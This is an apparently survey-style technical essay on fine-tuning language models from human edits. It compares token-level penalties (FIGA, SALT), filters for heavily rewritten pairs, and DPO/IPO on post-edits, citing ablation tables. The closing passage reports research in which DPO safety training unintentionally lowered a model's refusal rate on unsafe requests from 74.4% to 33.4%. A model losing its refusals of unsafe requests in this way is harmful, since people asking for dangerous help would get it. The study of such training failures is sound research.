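The texts come from a larger experiment with 42 professional editors, described in *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025). Three editors per language first corrected the texts in their usual software, and the researchers noted every word that at least two of the three had changed. Three more editors then worked on the same texts in a plain interface. Of the characters this second group changed, 55% in Italian and 40% in Dutch were in words that most of the first group had also changed.

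Some editors in the study saw colored highlights on words that might be wrong. Italian editors changed 5% of the characters without highlights and 12 to 16% with them, while Dutch editors changed 14% without highlights and only 9 to 11% with them. Within each language, the output was the same with or without highlights, so a diff partly records how the editing tool presented the text.

The same study measured how often editors miss errors. The researchers planted 13 serious mistakes in the translations, such as a missing negation, two swapped numbers and several wrong acronyms. Editors without highlights fixed only 44% of the mistakes. Half of these editors restored the negation, and none corrected the first wrong acronym. In a separate check of 148 segments, reviewers found 150 errors in the Italian machine output and an average of 98 after it was edited without highlights. For Dutch, the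 count fell from 134 to 101. The editors may have introduced some of the remaining errors. But a diff would have tagged most of the planted mistakes OK, and SALT would have rewarded them as professionally approved text.

Because editors disagree, one person's post-edit is a noisy sample of what needed changing. The disagreement doesn't make every flag wrong, since two editors can both be right about different faults. Translation leaves editors less freedom than most writing does, because the source sentence fixes the meaning. Editors rewriting a chatbot's essay can differ in more ways, so there is little reason to expect cleaner labels from them unless the edits are light.

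### What penalizing every flagged token did to FIGA

Wrong labels don't always ruin training, because a model can often average out noise. The most direct evidence is a 2023 ablation by Guo and colleagues, who changed one part of FIGA at a time. It is an old result, though, and the model was small: Alpaca-7b, trained on 17,333 pairs. All the runs below gave the same reward to the new words in the rewrite and differed only in which tokens of the original they penalized.

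| Flagged tokens that got a penalty | Average of seven tests | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model, before FIGA) | 31.7 | 39.2 | 33.7 | 3.96 |
| none | 34.2 | 41.0 | 37.0 | 4.61 |
| all | 28.1 | 28.1 | 24.0 | 3.01 |
| only those with probability above 0.55 | 34.9 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 4.62 |
| only those with probability below 0.55 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 27.2 | 3.80 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids popular falsehoods. The reward score is the grade a reward model gives the model's answers. Guo and colleagues give the threshold as a negative log-likelihood of 0.6, which is a probability of e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

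Penalizing every flagged token left the model worse than it was before training. The damage is clearest on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers. MMLU fell to 28.1, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. The reward score also fell, so the model's writing probably suffered too, although ChatGPT graded its written answers on two other tests slightly higher than the starting model's.

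Rewarding the new words and ignoring the old ones gave 34.2, most of the benefit with none of the risk. The best setting added only 0.7, nearly all of it from a five-point gain on TruthfulQA. That gain makes some sense, because a model is likely to generate popular falsehoods with confidence, and this setting penalizes only confident words. Still, the evidence for penalties here comes almost entirely from one test, and Guo and colleagues give no margins of error.

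In another run in the same paper, Guo and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's light revisions with independently written reference answers. The average number of edit operations per response rose from 39 to 76, and the average score dropped from 34.9 to 31.1, a little below the starting model's. The reward model rated the reference answers as better texts, so poor quality can't explain the drop. But the switch changed both the rewarded and the penalized words, and the result doesn't show which change lowered the score.

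### Wrong labels or an unstable loss?

The ablation can't show that penalizing correct tokens caused the fall from 34.9 to 28.1, because the threshold sorts tokens by probability and not by whether they were wrong. A confident mistake and a correct "$96" after "12 units at $8" are both above 0.55. The words of a cascade should mostly be above it too, since they follow naturally from what the model has already written, and the best setting still penalized them.

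Another explanation may lie in the gradients. The table compares how hard SALT's unlikelihood penalty, FIGA's penalty and a third, linear penalty push down a flagged token's raw score at different probabilities p. FIGA's β is set to 0.5, as in its experiments.

| Penalty | Push | p = 0.99 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood, −log(1 − p) | p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| FIGA, β log p | β(1 − p) | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
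| Linear, p itself | p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

The threshold removes the unlikely tokens, which FIGA's loss penalizes most strongly. So these tokens may have done the damage in the ablation because the penalty was so strong, whether or not they were mistakes. Guo and colleagues gave instability in training on negative examples as their reason for adding the threshold. If their program rechecks the threshold at every step, the threshold also stops the penalty once a token's probability has dropped to 0.55.

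Unlikelihood gives a cascade word such as "$96" almost the full push, and the probability it loses goes to the other tokens. Each alternative token's score rises by p/(1 − p) times that token's own probability, where p is the probability of the penalized word. When the penalized word was the only right answer, training therefore raises the scores of wrong ones. For example, if "$96" has a probability of 0.98 and two wrong figures have 0.01 each, the score of each wrong figure rises by 0.49.

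*Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) treats choosing the tokens and shaping the loss as two separate problems. It trains a model to move away from the predictions of a "negative teacher" that reasons badly. Plain unlikelihood would penalize every word to which this teacher gives high probability, including ordinary grammar, punctuation and spaces. The paper lists exploding losses and gradients as a risk. The loss does grow without limit as a token's probability approaches 1, but the gradient on the token's raw score can't exceed 1 in size. The more likely problem is that a text contains many such tokens, and all of them get gradients near that limit at once.

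A small weight on the penalty seems to limit the damage. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, applied unlikelihood to every token of 50,000 wrong solutions to math problems, chosen because the model assigned them high probability. A wrong solution can contain many correct steps, so this penalizes a lot of correct text. The researchers kept the weight low to avoid destabilizing the training. Average accuracy before reinforcement learning was 25.6% for a small model and 37.0% for a larger one, compared with 26.2% and 38.8% when training on correct solutions alone. These drops are much smaller than FIGA's.

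The linear penalty pushes only weakly when a token's probability p is near 0 or 1. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives this p(1 − p) push for training that penalizes a model's wrong answers, and *RIFT* (2026) adopts a linear penalty on bad examples because its gradients stay bounded. The push on the raw scores nearly vanishes at p = 0.99, although *RIFT* presents the penalty as a strong correction for confident errors. This protects "$96" but also leaves confident mistakes nearly uncorrected.

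Results from preference training also suggest that unlikely tokens aren't harmful to train on in themselves. *ConfPO* (2025) restricts the loss to some of the tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. Using only the low-confidence tokens worked better than using all of them, while using only the high-confidence ones brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. This looks like the opposite of FIGA's result. One of the many differences between the two methods is that losses like DPO's flatten out once the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, whereas FIGA's penalty never does. That fits the idea that the unbounded loss caused much of FIGA's damage.

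Better labels don't fully solve the problem, because even human error marks can include text that wasn't wrong. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi et al., 2024) trains translation models on errors marked by professional translators. In one example, the translators marked "disguise", which the model processes as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". Only "dis" was a bad choice, since "guise" is the natural next token after "a blessing in dis". The paper therefore applies the unlikelihood loss to the probability of the whole marked span instead of to each token.

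Suppose "dis" had a probability of 0.3 and "guise" 0.99. Unlikelihood applied to each token separately would push them down by 0.30 and 0.99, so most of the penalty would fall on "guise", which isn't the mistake. Applied to the whole stretch, it would push them down by about 0.30 and 0.004. Using the whole stretch helps only if the mistake and its consequences are next to each other. In the invoice, "$96" is a flagged stretch of its own, and for a single token the two losses are identical. In HJQE's German validation set, 57% of the stretches that the diff flags are one token long.

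Zhang and colleagues also ignore correct words after the first error, whereas SALT rewards them. They report that ignoring these words can improve results a great deal. For English to German, Zhang and colleagues' method did better than DPO on the same translations, which suggests that accurate word labels are worth having. Of the several losses they compared on the same human marks, unlikelihood worked best. But they didn't test the labels that a diff would have given, while Guo and colleagues varied which tokens were flagged and kept the loss the same.

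A proper test would vary both, and none of these studies does. HJQE has most of what it needs, because the same 7,000 German translations carry the diff's tags and the experts' marks. One could train copies of a single translation model and penalize a different group of tokens in each:

- every flagged token;
- flagged tokens that the experts also marked;
- flagged tokens that the experts accepted;
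- tokens that both the editor and the experts left alone.

Each group would need a run with each of the three penalties. The groups should also have the same number of tokens and similar probabilities. Otherwise the accepted words, which are probably more predictable, would get larger or smaller pushes than the real errors, and the comparison would have the same problem as FIGA's threshold.

If the damage comes from penalizing words that weren't wrong, penalizing accepted words should hurt more than penalizing real errors, whichever loss is used. If it comes from the loss itself, FIGA's penalty should do harm even when every penalized word was a mistake, and switching to the linear penalty should remove most of that harm. Both could easily be true. A gentler loss would then close part of the 6.8-point gap between FIGA's best run and the run that penalized everything, and only better labels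 could close the rest.

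## When should a heavily rewritten pair be thrown away?

Heavy rewrites give the least reliable labels, so the simplest remedy is to leave them out of training. That requires a cut-off. Yao and colleagues published the clearest one, which they needed for reference summaries that people had written independently of the model's drafts.

### The two filters in SALT

When they aligned these summaries with the drafts, 45.59% of the summaries' tokens came out as changed, compared with 6.17% for the clinicians' edits. To keep training stable, they cleaned up the labels in two steps:

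- They removed the flag from any token of the original that had no flagged token next to it. Such lone tokens, they reasoned, are often punctuation or plural endings, while longer runs are more likely to be important errors.
- They discarded every pair in which more than 60% of the original's tokens still had a flag.

The share of changed tokens fell to 19.07%, at a cost of 21.38% of the data.

Discarding pairs can't by itself explain the drop from 45.59% to 19.07%. If all pairs count equally and every discarded pair was 100% changed, the remaining pairs would still average (45.59 − 21.38) / 0.7862, or about 31%. Removing the lone flags therefore probably accounts for much of the drop. But those flags are on the original, while the 45.59% is a share of the rewrite. Yao and colleagues don't specify which text the 19.07% refers to, so the two figures may not be comparable.

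SALT treats every token of the original as either changed or kept, so when the filter removes the flag from a lone token, that token counts as kept and training raises its probability. This is harmless for a comma. But if an editor corrects "12 units" to "15 units" and leaves the neighboring words unchanged, the filter removes the flag from "12", and training rewards the wrong number instead of penalizing it.

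With both filters in place, training with the penalties slightly raised the overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-1), from 36.09 to 36.57, on conversations the model hadn't seen. Yao and colleagues report no run without the filters and no cut-off other than 60%, so it's unclear whether 40% or 80% would have worked better.

### How small details move a pair across the line

The rule discards only pairs with an edit ratio above 60%, so it keeps the aspirin pair, whose ratio is exactly 60% when measured on the original. Without the lone flag on "daily", that ratio would be 40%. If the ratio were measured on the rewrite instead, it would be 67% and the pair would be discarded.

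The real filter counts tokens, and a tokenizer may split some of these words. The table shows what happens if it splits one word into two pieces, using the Needleman-Wunsch scoring described earlier:

| Tokens | Share of the original | After removing lone flags | Share of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per word | 60% | 40% | 67% |
| "aspirin" in two pieces | 50% | 33% | 57% |
| "daily" in two pieces | 67% or 83% | 67% or 83% | 67% or 83% |

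The last row has two values because two alignments tie. Matching "aspirin" gives two matches and six edits, while leaving it unmatched gives one match and five edits, and both score −4. The pair is over the limit either way, even though the editor made the same correction in all three rows.

Length matters even more. If the aspirin sentence is in a note with 20 other words that the editor leaves unchanged, the flagged share is 3 of 25, or 12%. But clinical notes also contain many entries as short as one word. Suppose a model lists a patient's allergy as "Penicillin" and the doctor changes it to "Sulfa". If "Penicillin" is a single token, the first filter removes its flag and SALT rewards the wrong drug. If it is three tokens, the entry is 100% changed and the second filter discards it.

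To limit wrong penalties, it makes sense to measure the share of the original's tokens that changed, since the penalties apply to the original's tokens. But this measure misses additions entirely, which is why the expanded "Fish oil" entry scored 0%. Clinicians often add things the model had no way of knowing, so limiting what gets rewarded in training would require measuring the share of the rewrite's tokens that are new.

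### Git's threshold for a complete rewrite

Programmers had a similar problem long before anyone trained language models on edits. Git, which tracks versions of files, has an option for recognizing files that someone has completely rewritten. Without it, a comparison shows deletions and insertions mixed with what the documentation in *diffcore-rename* calls "a very few lines that happen to match textually". Chance matches like these cause a diff to mark words as approved when the editor threw them out.

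The manual describes two tests. The program first adds up deletions and insertions. If the total exceeds 50% of the size of the smaller version, it treats the old and new versions as separate files so that it can look for the old text elsewhere. It then counts only deletions and rejoins the two versions unless the editor deleted most of the old file. For example, removing 10 lines from a 100-line file and adding 910 exceeds the 50% threshold, but the program doesn't treat the change as a complete rewrite because 90 of the old lines survive.

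Junio Hamano, who wrote this part of the program, explains in *diffcore-break.c* (2005) that if someone deletes 97 of 100 lines, the change is a 97% rewrite whether they then add 27 lines or 997. So the final decision, like SALT's, depends only on how much of the original survives. The code also ignores very small files, which avoids the trouble with one-word entries.

According to the manual, the 50% test divides the total deletions and additions by the size of the smaller version, but the code in that file divides by the size of the larger one. If someone deletes 20 lines from a 100-line document and adds 35, the result is 55% under the manual's rule and 48% under the code's.

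The limit on deletions has also changed. Hamano (2006), in *Tweak break/merge score to adjust to the new delta generation code*, lowered it from the original 80% to 75%. A better matching program had started to find more reused text, so the same rewrites scored lower, and lowering the limit kept the program's behavior about the same. One current page of documentation gives 60% and another still gives 80%.

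Whether a pair passes a cut-off for training data also depends on the alignment program. When the sentences about blood pressure and the tablet swap places, one alignment flags 10 of their 20 words and another flags all 20, so SALT's limit keeps the pair under the first alignment and discards it under the second.

When Git detects a complete rewrite, it shows the whole old text as deleted and the whole new text as inserted. In effect, it keeps the pair but drops the word-by-word comparison. The closest equivalent in training is to keep the two texts as a plain preference pair.

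### Cleaning rules for grammar correction

Research on grammar correction uses pairs of faulty and corrected sentences, often from websites where the edits vary widely. *Enhancing Grammatical Error Detection using BERT with Cleaned Lang-8 Dataset* (2024) starts from corrections that users of a language-learning site made to each other's writing. It keeps only sentences of up to 100 characters whose two versions are 7 to 42 character edits apart, "neither too close nor too far". This step cut the data from 1,182,692 sentences to 227,527, about 19% of the original.

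The lower limit would be a poor choice for learning from a diff. Changing "go" to "goes" takes two character edits, so the rule removes many ordinary grammar corrections, which give some of the clearest labels. It makes more sense for that project, which aimed to train a model to judge whole sentences as correct or incorrect. The upper limit ignores sentence length, so 42 edits can replace every character of a 42-character sentence but less than half of a 100-character one.

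A cap on edit size also removes some kinds of correction more than others. In *JFLEG* (2017), editors rewrote sentences to sound natural, and the rewrites differ from the originals by 13 characters on average, compared with 3 to 6 in earlier collections. *JFLEG* argues that minimal edits artificially restrict what an editor can change and often leave a sentence that no native speaker would write. A strict cap would remove these natural-sounding rewrites first and leave mostly corrections of spelling and agreement.

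Light edits aren't always good, either. In *Introducing OmniGEC* (Kovalchuk, Romanyshyn and Ivaniuk, 2025), volunteers graded samples of Ukrainian corrections from 1 to 5. Edits by Wikipedia contributors were the lightest, at 4.79 character edits per 100 characters, but got the lowest average grade, 3.05. GPT-4o-mini's corrections averaged 3.66 in one collection, with 10.98 character edits per 100 characters, and 3.52 in another, with 18.20.

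Part of the reason is that Wikipedia contributors often update a date or statistic that may have been right when it was written. An edit-size filter keeps such a small edit, and a diff then marks the old figure as an error. Other poor samples contained very large deletions or additions, which the filter would remove. Differences between the texts and between human and AI editors could also explain some of the gap in grades.

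*Corpora Generation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019) filters only lightly when it builds a large collection from Wikipedia's revision history, although the vast majority of the changes aren't grammar corrections. Light filtering is less risky here than it would be for SALT, because a grammar corrector normally learns to write the new version and has no separate penalty for the old one. A needless change may teach it to edit too freely, but won't directly lower the probability of a correct word.

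When the editor is a language model, a cut-off can also remove bad edits. *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Bootstrapping LLMs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) removes rewrites that share too little with the original, because the rewriting model may have invented something or because large changes are harder to learn from. There is less reason to suspect invention when the editor is a doctor who has met the patient.

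### Filters that remove pairs for being too similar

Training on preference pairs can call for the opposite filter. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) collected human and machine translations of each sentence and used a program to measure how much of the source each translation covered. They then trained with DPO, using the translation with the highest coverage as the chosen one and the translation with the lowest as the rejected one.

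They then removed pairs whose coverage scores differed by less than 5 points out of 100. They also removed pairs with a similarity above 0.9 according to LaBSE, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. They were concerned that good translation tools often produce nearly the same translation, and that a model trained to choose between them learns little. They set both limits empirically, without reporting how other values performed.

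A pair that differs by a single word is ideal for SALT but would often fail this test. The right filter therefore depends on the loss, since DPO needs two clearly different texts and a token-level loss needs two that are mostly the same.

Edit ratios compare wording, though, while LaBSE compares meaning. If an editor rewords a whole paragraph without changing what it says, the edit ratio and the similarity are both high, so both filters discard the pair. That seems right, since the original contained no error. When the wording and the meaning have both changed a lot, the original may have been wrong throughout, but a filter on edit size discards the pair, while a filter on similarity keeps it. Adding a missing "not" changes the meaning completely, but a model like LaBSE may still rate the two sentences as very similar because they differ by only one word, so a similarity filter could discard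 a real correction.

### What discarding takes out of the data

The argument for discarding heavily rewritten pairs is that large edits contain more needless changes. The best direct evidence comes from code. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), researchers gave five leading models 2,000 pieces of code with deliberate faults, each with a known minimal fix. They measured how far each successful repair went beyond that fix and had GPT-5.5 label the needless edits without telling it which model had written the repair.

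Among repairs no larger than the minimal fix, 98.3% contained no needless edits. As the repairs grew, that share fell to 64.8%, 29.6%, 14.5% and 2.1%. In a separate manual check of 100 of the larger repairs, most of the excess was also over-editing.

The share fell gradually, so no size stands out as a natural cut-off. The measure also can't be computed for a doctor's rewrite of a clinical note, because it subtracts the necessary change and nobody knows the minimal fix. The ordinary edit ratio doesn't require the minimal fix, but it counts necessary and needless changes together.

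As a result, very different responses can have the same ratio. Suppose the diff flags 14 of the 20 tokens in each of two drafts. In one draft, the only error is a one-token diagnosis, and the other 13 flagged tokens describe a treatment that follows from it. In the other, the model invented all 14. SALT's rule discards both because their ratio is 70%. But it keeps the passage about iron, at 16%, although most of that passage's flags were wrong.

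A filter that removes heavily rewritten pairs can discard the model's worst drafts, including invented ones. Suppose that in 50 of every 1,000 notes a model records a relative's illnesses as the patient's own, and doctors rewrite those notes almost completely. The filter removes all 50, so the model trains on the other 950 and keeps making the mistake. The filter then removes the new corrections too. If the developers also filter their test data this way, their test scores won't reflect the problem. The developers could at least read a sample of the removed pairs and leave the test data unfiltered.

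Such selection can begin before anyone edits. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) paid people to improve responses from language models. They left out perfect responses, and also those that most raters had called "not helpful", because these would need a complete rewrite. This was reasonable for training a model to edit, but the resulting data contain few examples of how people deal with a response that fails altogether.

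A model trained on light edits returned the original unchanged in a substantial fraction of cases. Wang and colleagues suspect that it learned to copy as a shortcut, because editors keep most of the early tokens and copying gives a low loss on most of the text. A model learning to edit may need some heavy rewrites to learn that large changes are sometimes right.

If a response is wrong almost everywhere, nearly all its tokens get the same label, so labelling each token adds little to a judgement on the whole response. This eases the worry about lost failures and supports dropping the token labels, but it doesn't require dropping the pair, because the rewrite is still a text that an expert approved. In FIGA's tests, rewarding the new words and ignoring the old ones gave most of the benefit of the best setting. For pairs above the cut-off, a less wasteful rule would remove only the penalties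 on the old words and keep the rewrite for ordinary training, as long as the model could have known the new facts in it.

### Softer rules

A fixed cut-off gives the largest total penalty to pairs that it almost discards. With a cut-off of 60%, a 100-token original with 60 flagged tokens gets 60 full penalties, while one with 61 gets none.

One alternative is to make the penalties weaker as the edit ratio rises. Let r be the flagged share of the original. Multiplying each penalty by 1 − r gives a total proportional to r(1 − r), which is highest when half the text has changed. Squaring the weight moves the peak down to one third. The table shows the total for a 100-token original, where 1 is a penalty at full strength:

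| Flagged tokens | No filter | 60% cut-off | Weight 1 − r | Weight (1 − r)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 21 | 14.7 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 24 | 9.6 |
| 61 | 61 | 0 | 23.8 | 9.3 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |

These weights remove the jump at 60%, which fits the gradual rise in needless edits in the code repairs. But every flagged token in a pair still gets the same weight. The penalties on the wrong diagnosis and the 13 tokens that follow from it shrink by the same proportion, so the share that falls on correct words doesn't change. Yao and colleagues didn't try this kind of weighting, so its benefit over a plain cut-off is a guess.

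The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how serious the error was. In *LocQE*, Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026) use translators' corrections to train a model that scores translations. For one part of the training, they turn the amount of editing into a score out of 100, then subtract another 20 points if the translator had to fix a number, a web address or an item that should have stayed untranslated. These fixes change only a few characters but correct major errors. For the other part, they use corrected and uncorrected versions as preference pairs, with no limit on the size of the edit. An adjustment like the 20-point deduction could protect the penalty on a wrong number in a heavy rewrite, but it would also protect the penalties on a correct subtotal and total.

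Another option is to apply the cut-off to each sentence. Suppose a note has ten sentences of ten words, and the editor replaces seven of them entirely and corrects one word in each of the other three. The flagged share is 73%, so a cut-off for the whole pair discards the note. Applying it to each sentence discards only the seven replaced sentences and keeps the three single-word corrections, which are the clearest labels in the note. This option requires removing SALT's first filter, which would turn those three lone flags into rewards.

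To do this, a program first has to work out which sentences belong together. *Text Editing by Command* (2020), which extracted nearly 12 million sentence edits from Wikipedia, compares each old sentence with the new sentences near it and pairs two of them if their BLEU score, a measure of shared word sequences, is above 0.1. Unpaired old sentences count as deletions and unpaired new ones as insertions. This method would pair each of the two swapped sentences with its identical copy and flag none of their 20 words.

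This method works less well on short sentences. The two versions of the aspirin sentence share no pair of neighboring words, so their BLEU score is 0 and the method would treat them as unrelated. Hämmerl and colleagues also found word-based edit rates unstable on short segments and switched to a measure that also compares characters. In a short sentence, one or two words can change whether a pair passes the cut-off, so very short sentences probably need to be judged together with their neighbors.

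Keeping part of a heavy rewrite also leaves gaps in the context. If the editor replaced a sentence about aspirin with one about ibuprofen, a later "she takes it daily" may stay unchanged even though "it" now means a different drug. Filtering sentence by sentence can also miss a cascade of changes caused by one error. In a long invoice with a wrong quantity, the correction changes only one or two figures per line, so every line passes the filter, and a subtotal calculated correctly from the wrong quantity is still penalized.

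## What if the whole original is treated as rejected?

Even when a diff can't show which words were wrong, the editor's work still supports one judgement: the rewrite is better than the original. Whole-response rejection trains on that judgement alone. It takes the rewrite as the chosen text and the entire original as the rejected one, so it needs no alignment and no flags. The DPO loss becomes:

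−log σ( β log [π(rewrite) / π_ref(rewrite)] − β log [π(original) / π_ref(original)] )

For the invoice with the wrong quantity, these labels rank the corrected version above the draft, but they don't mark "$96" or any other single figure as right or wrong.

### The penalty still reaches single words

Training can only make a text less likely by making its tokens less likely. Each DPO step raises the log-probability of every token in the rewrite and lowers that of every token in the original, using the same weight, w, for all of them. This weight is β(1 − σ(m)), where m is the expression inside the σ of the loss. Training starts with m = 0, so if β is 0.1, w starts at 0.05.

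*TAB-PO* (2026) points out an exception. Up to the first difference, the two texts contain the same tokens in the same context, so the pushes cancel exactly. In the aspirin example, the probability of "patient" doesn't change. "Aspirin" comes after the first difference, so it becomes more likely after "patient doesn't want to take" and less likely after "patient takes one".

DPO pushes down the raw score of each token in the original by w(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. Suppose the model gave "12" a probability of 0.6 and the correctly calculated "$96" a probability of 0.98. At the start of training, DPO pushes "12" down by 0.02 and "$96" by 0.001, while SALT would push them down by 0.6 and 0.98. So DPO pushes the most predictable words of a cascade only slightly, at least at first. It pushes more on ordinary wording that had several plausible alternatives. A harmless word with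 a probability of 0.3 is pushed down by 0.035, which is more than the push on the wrong quantity, "12".

Like FIGA's penalty, this push grows as a word becomes less likely, but it fades once the model clearly separates the two texts.

### The same edit as a preference, a target or a cost

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* examines when such training is justified. Misra and colleagues use the rewrite as a target for supervised fine-tuning, the original and the rewrite as a preference pair for DPO, and the edit distance as a penalty that reinforcement learning can reduce.

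DPO assumes the same link between scores and preferences as a reward model does, known as the Bradley-Terry model. Usually a judge compares two responses from the model. Here the editor wrote one of them, so the assumption needs a new argument. Misra and colleagues start from what they call the balance equation:

q(original → rewrite) / q(rewrite → original) = π\*(rewrite) / π\*(original)

Here q is the probability that a user who receives one text turns it into the other. π\* is the probability that an ideal model writes a given text, where the ideal model needs little editing and stays close to the starting model. If the ideal model would write B four times as often as A, a user who receives A must be four times as likely to turn it into B as a user who receives B is to turn it into A.

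A pair can arise because the model wrote A and the user changed it to B, or the other way round. Comparing the probabilities of these two histories gives a Bradley-Terry preference:

P(rewrite preferred) = σ( [c(original) − c(rewrite)] / β )

The cost c is the amount of editing that a user would be expected to do on a text. (The paper prints the formula without the division by β, but its definition of the ideal model implies it.)

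The balance equation works well for differences in taste. If some doctors spell out abbreviations and others introduce them, the two habits offset each other in the pooled data. The equation works less well when a doctor adds a lab result that the model never saw, because the original is then penalized heavily for an omission that no amount of training could prevent.

Misra and colleagues also assume that a user produces the ideal response in a single edit with probability at least γ. Fine-tuning on rewrites then leaves an error of up to roughly (1 − γ) times the distance between the starting model and the ideal one, and more data doesn't remove it. DPO avoids this error because it only needs the rewrite to be better than the original. But it may need many more pairs if the data cover too few of the responses the trained model might write. Learning from the cost works best when the cost is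 simple to predict and the starting model produces good responses fairly often.

They tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with another language model, Qwen 3 32B, acting as the user. This user had hidden preferences, such as summaries in question-and-answer form. A "strong" user edited for all of them, and a "weak" user for only some. The table shows the edits that the strong user needed per token of the trained model's response, so lower is better:

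| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on rewrites | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

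The last row is an ensemble that tries the three trained models on live requests and increasingly picks the one whose responses need the least editing. It is never the best in any column, but it trails the best method by at most 0.16. The combined loss also trails by at most 0.16, while fine-tuning trails by up to 0.58 and DPO by up to 0.87.

The summaries matter most here because they were rewritten so heavily. The strong user made almost one edit per token of the untrained model's response, and training with DPO on such edits gave worse results than no training. Part of the problem was that models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers trimmed the repetitions before scoring.

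They didn't test reinforcement learning on the edit cost, which handles paraphrase poorly. Changing "The patient is not taking aspirin any more" to "She has stopped aspirin" takes seven word edits on eight words, an edit cost of 0.88. Adding the missing "no" to "Patient reports chest pain" takes one edit on four words, an edit cost of 0.25. The harmless sentence gets more than three times the edit cost of the dangerous one, so the measure reflects the amount of typing better than the seriousness of the error. DPO avoids this problem because each pair counts as one preference, however much the editor changed. The theory also allows other measures of distance, including ones that compare meaning.

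### What happened on light edits?

On light edits, word labels have performed better than DPO. Yao and colleagues compared SALT with DPO on the clinicians' corrections, using a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. SALT scored 0.394 on ROUGE-1, while DPO scored 0.379 with β at 0.1 and 0.372 with β at 0.5. Plain fine-tuning on the edited summaries scored 0.381, slightly above both DPO runs, though DPO at the lower β beat it on two of the other measures.

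Yao and colleagues suggest that DPO does badly because it penalizes the entire rejected summary, most of whose words also appear in the chosen one. But in DPO's loss, the contributions of words before the first change cancel exactly, and those of later shared words nearly cancel when the edit is light. A likelier cause is that DPO doesn't separately raise the probability of the words clinicians kept, as SALT does, and learns nothing from the many summaries they probably left unchanged, because the chosen and rejected texts are identical. SALT and fine-tuning treat those summaries as good examples.

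*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test, in translation, but doesn't compare the method to SALT. The researchers trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model, on 7,000 machine translations into German and 9,290 into Russian, with the post-edit as the chosen text and the machine translation as the rejected one. Instead of DPO they used IPO, a close relative that aims for a fixed gap between the two texts and penalizes any larger or smaller gap.

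The scores below come from XCOMET-XXL, a model that grades translations, used here without a reference translation. The human post-edits scored 97.01 for German and 93.78 for Russian.

| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Fine-tuning on post-edits | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Both losses together | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
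| Fine-tuning, then both losses | 97.57 | 94.76 |

Before training, the model often translated the instructions into Russian instead of translating the sentence. IPO alone couldn't fix this, because a preference loss can make one text more likely than another while leaving both so unlikely that the model never writes either. Fine-tuning taught the model the task, and adding preferences then improved the results.

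Fine-tuning on the post-edits also raised the probability of the faulty machine translations, although the model never saw them in training. For Russian, it raised their probability more than that of the post-edits. The two texts are so similar that making one more likely as a whole also makes the other more likely.

The Russian dataset is lightly edited on average, but the sentences that editors changed were edited more heavily than the average suggests. Editors made 13.6 edits per 100 words in the training set and left 56.7% of the sentences unchanged. If changed and unchanged sentences have similar lengths, the changed ones had about 31 edits per 100 words.

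### When the rewrite becomes less likely too

In the German experiment, IPO instead made both texts less likely. DPO can do the same, because its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected texts. If the rewrite's log-probability falls by 2 and the original's by 5, the gap grows by 3 and the loss falls, even though the model is now less likely to write the text the editor approved.

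The condition for this is simple. Let g_c and g_r be the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the log-probability of the chosen and rejected texts fastest. A DPO step moves along g_c − g_r. The chosen text's log-probability therefore changes in proportion to

g_c · (g_c − g_r) = |g_c|² − g_c · g_r

and it falls whenever g_c · g_r is larger than |g_c|². *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) discusses this dependence under the name gradient entanglement.

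In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and show that it can do harm. They trained models to prefer one single-word answer to another. Training OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and made other words, including "Yes", more likely.

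A toy example shows how the opposite answer can win. A language model scores each possible next word by comparing its internal state with a vector for that word. Let the vectors have two coordinates, one for negativity and one for mildness:

| Word | Vector | Change in score after a step along (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 |

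Training moves the internal state along the difference between "No" and "Never", which is (−1, 1). This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended. But both words are negative, so the difference between them points away from negativity, and "Yes" rises the most.

The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

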